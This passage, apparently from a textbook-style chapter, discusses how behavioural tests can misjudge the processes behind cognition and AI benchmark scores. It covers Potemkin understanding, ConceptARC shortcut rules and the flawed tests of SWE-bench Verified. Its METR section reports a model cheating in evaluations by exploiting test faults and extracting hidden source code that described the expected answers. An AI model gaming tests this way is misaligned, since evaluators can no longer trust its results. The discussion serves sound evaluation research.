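Several psychologists rejected Anderson's conclusion. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, disputed the assumption that a reversible function connects the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. If he was right, the theorem could be valid without applying to the theories psychologists were comparing.

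Pylyshyn's objection concerns explanation. In *Rules and Representations* (1988), he asks readers to imagine two theories that predict the same responses at the same times. One calculates each reaction time from an equation, and the other derives it from the number of operations the process performs. Psychologists would prefer the second because it explains why some responses take longer. This is the idea behind strong equivalence, in which a theory matches a person's steps as well as their answers.

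Timing and errors can provide evidence of those steps. Reaction times that rise with the tilt of a letter suggest a process that does more work on letters that are tilted further. But a theorist who can choose any basic operations, and any duration for each, can fit almost any set of times. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), Pylyshyn therefore argued that researchers need independent evidence about which operations are built into the mind. He proposed that an operation is not built in if a person's beliefs or goals can influence it. If people mentally rotated a letter more slowly after hearing that it was made of lead, their times would at least partly reflect what they know about heavy objects, rather than just the speed of a fixed mechanism for rotating images.

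Even a clear pattern of response times can have two explanations. Dawson's textbook chapter *Cognitive Architectures* discusses Saul Sternberg's memory experiments, in which people memorised a short list and then decided whether a new item was on it. Each extra item on the list added about the same amount of time to their response. People may check the items one by one, so that if each check takes 40 milliseconds, four items take 160. But a process that checks all four at once with a fixed total capacity would work on each at a quarter of the speed, and would also take 160 milliseconds.

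Anderson thought that evidence other than behaviour might help, but his examples supported different conclusions. A single code for everything would be more parsimonious, because one set of laws could then cover both words and pictures. Using several codes, however, could be more efficient. Programmers had added arrays and strings to the programming language LISP, which originally had only lists, because using lists for every kind of data was too slow. Anderson concluded that such criteria might show whether the mind uses more than one code, but not what the codes are like.

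Direct observation would be more decisive, and Anderson agreed that seeing a brain operate on pictures or propositions would seem to settle the matter. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that evidence can choose between computational models of the mind only if each type of computational state correlates with a type of brain state. This is a problem for anyone who thinks human cognition is computation but denies that such correlations exist, though not necessarily for a functionalist who expects correlations within one species and different realisers elsewhere.

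Researchers can observe artificial networks directly, but people outside the company that owns a commercial model often cannot access its internal states. They have to rely on its behaviour, so the design of the test matters a great deal.

### Tests that assume a human test-taker

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity to the degree that its score measures the property it is meant to measure. The same test can have high validity for one group and low validity for another. A written logic puzzle may be a good test of reasoning for fluent readers, but for someone still learning the language, the score also depends on vocabulary.

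*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) explains why tests designed for people may have low validity for machines. An examiner can test a person's understanding of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Suppose that people who misunderstand "prime number" either think every odd number above 1 is prime or think that 1 is prime. Asking about 9 and 1 would catch both mistakes, so any person who answered both correctly would understand the concept. But a machine might answer both correctly and still get 61 wrong because it makes a mistake that no person makes, such as treating every number above 50 that ends in 1 as not prime.

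Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but often failed to recognise examples, write their own or edit a passage to fit a concept. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not.

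People can also define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Some of the adults mentioned earlier who classified 798 as odd could state the rule for even numbers. Models have improved since 2025, so the error rates may no longer apply. But even if models scored higher on the same questions, the examiner would still need evidence that those questions detect the mistakes machines make.

### Correct answers from unintended rules

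ConceptARC is a set of 480 grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports accuracies of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. At medium effort, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when the grids were written as numbers. People who saw the grids as pictures solved 73%. This is lower than the 2023 figure for people partly because it counts only first attempts.

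The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. They classified a rule as intended if it used the concept the puzzle was about, as unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and as incorrect if it did not fit them. In one puzzle, numbers stood for colours, and the answer was the colour in the middle of a line. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the numbers that appeared least often. This gave the right answer, but it relied on the values of the numbers, which were arbitrary.

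When the models could also run programs, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Counting only correct answers would therefore overstate how often the models found the intended idea.

The opposite happened when the models saw pictures. With programs available, o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often recognised what to do but could not produce the right grid, so its score understated its grasp of the concepts.

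The percentages make the comparison with people look more certain than it is. For about 19% of their correct answers, people gave no rule or one too unclear to classify. If all of those answers came from unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the reported one. People also saw pictures while the models read numbers, and nobody tested whether people given numbers would take the same shortcuts.

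A model might not have used the rule it stated, either. The researchers found that the answer matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined, which is reassuring. But when they ran each model three times on 48 test cases, the rule fell into the same category every time in only a little over half of the cases. The results therefore describe tendencies more than fixed strategies.

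*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, and tested more recent models on them. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids, but even the best model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles, so the successes seem to cluster in certain puzzles. The models may have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one for many others.

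Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tended to produce similar activity even when their rules and settings were very different. Activity was less similar across puzzles that shared a concept such as "inside and outside". The models thus seem to form abstractions, though often not the ones the puzzles were designed to test. The study used only models with public weights, so it does not show whether the strongest commercial models still rely on unintended rules.

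### Matching judgements and different criteria

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al., 2025) looked for a similar gap in judgements about news. The study collected the homepages of 7,715 English-language news sites. NewsGuard, a ratings company, considered half of the sites reliable and half unreliable. Language models classified them without being given examples or a definition of reliability. In a separate experiment, models and people followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, gathering material and justifying a verdict.

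The models often agreed with the experts' ratings, but their criteria differed from people's. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words and reliability. If so, a hoax written in sober language should mislead the models more than it misleads people who check the source.

The models might not have used the criteria they stated, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition did not match how it added. They might also have read about well-known sites during training, so their agreement with the ratings does not establish that they judged the homepages. Newer models might choose different criteria, and researchers would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

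### Memory and loopholes

Puzzles and news ratings leave some doubt about which rule a model followed. In software tests, a model may have already seen the answer, or the test may reject good work. SWE-bench Verified gives models real software problems to fix and then runs tests on their code. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, published in February 2026, found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

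The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. This is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that models often failed. A model could fail one of the flawed problems despite solving it correctly, or pass because it had memorised the solution that the tests required. Testing newer models does not remove these flaws, and those models may have been trained on even more of the published solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

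METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated during testing. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

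METR's estimate depends on how it treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

To see where the differences come from, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The first figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those four tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are typical, but in METR's case it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

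METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. Based on other benchmark results, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, so the size of the problem may differ in other models. METR adds that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

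The usual method can fit the behavioural view even though it considers how the model reached its answer, because extracting hidden code is also something the model does. An evaluator who records the model's actions as well as its final submission can detect at least some cheating without examining the model's internal activity.

### Ways to tell processes apart

Researchers can use several methods to test whether a score came from the process they had in mind. Most of these still rely on behaviour.

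| Method | What it can reveal | What can mislead | Behavioural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished items | Reliance on memorised answers | New items may allow the same shortcuts | Yes |
| Altered items | Reliance on a superficial feature | The change may make the task harder | Yes |
| Learning curves | Gradual memorisation or discovery of a rule | Learning speed also depends on other things | Yes, if the system normally learns |
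| Transfer | A method that extends to related tasks | A system may fail to use what it knows | Yes, unless it requires retraining |
| Error patterns | Different methods behind equal scores | Different methods can make the same mistakes | Yes |
| Inspection of internals | The steps themselves | The system may not use the information found | No |

Testing with unpublished items would expose a model that had memorised the solutions in SWE-bench, but not one that had learned a trick that also works on new problems. Altering the items can expose such a trick. In the puzzle about the middle colour, a tester could change which number stands for each colour. Claude's rule might then select a different colour, while a rule about position would not. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models also depend on the standard numbering in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. But altering an item can add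 a new demand, as in the dispute about shuffled alphabets, so testers need to check why a score dropped. They might give people the same altered items, although people and models may not find the same changes difficult.

Learning curves show how performance changes with experience. A network that memorised half of the sums modulo 59 and guessed the rest would get about half right overall, but fewer than 2% of the sums it had not seen. A network that had found a general method would do well on both measures. Researchers therefore track performance on unseen questions separately during training. The speed of learning is harder to interpret, because two networks with the same method can learn at different rates if one has more spare neurons.

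Transfer tests measure whether learning one task helps with another that needs the same knowledge. The model that predicted planetary orbits but not forces failed this kind of test, though it might have contained relevant knowledge that the extra training did not bring out. Retraining a model whose weights are normally fixed also changes the system being tested.

Some mistakes show which of two methods a system is using, even if the methods usually give the same answer. Suppose one system adds 36 and 59 digit by digit and sometimes fails to carry the 1, which gives 85. Another works out the last digit exactly but only estimates the size of the answer, so it might give 85 or 105. An answer of 85 fits both methods, but 105 fits only the second. A system that never makes a mistake provides no evidence of this kind, so the tester has to make the questions harder or limit the time.

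Inspection can reveal differences that do not affect any output. Researchers can look for a pattern of activity that carries some information, then alter it and see whether the answer changes. The second step matters because a network may contain information it does not use. Mondorf and colleagues' groups of similar puzzles are evidence of how the models organise the puzzles, but similarity alone does not establish that the models use this organisation to solve them. Reading a model's written reasoning is not inspection in this sense.

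Researchers who can inspect a network may still disagree about how to describe what they find, as they did about the Clock and the Pizza. An accurate account of the steps also does not settle whether those steps amount to intelligence, a question on which Block and the behaviourists disagree.
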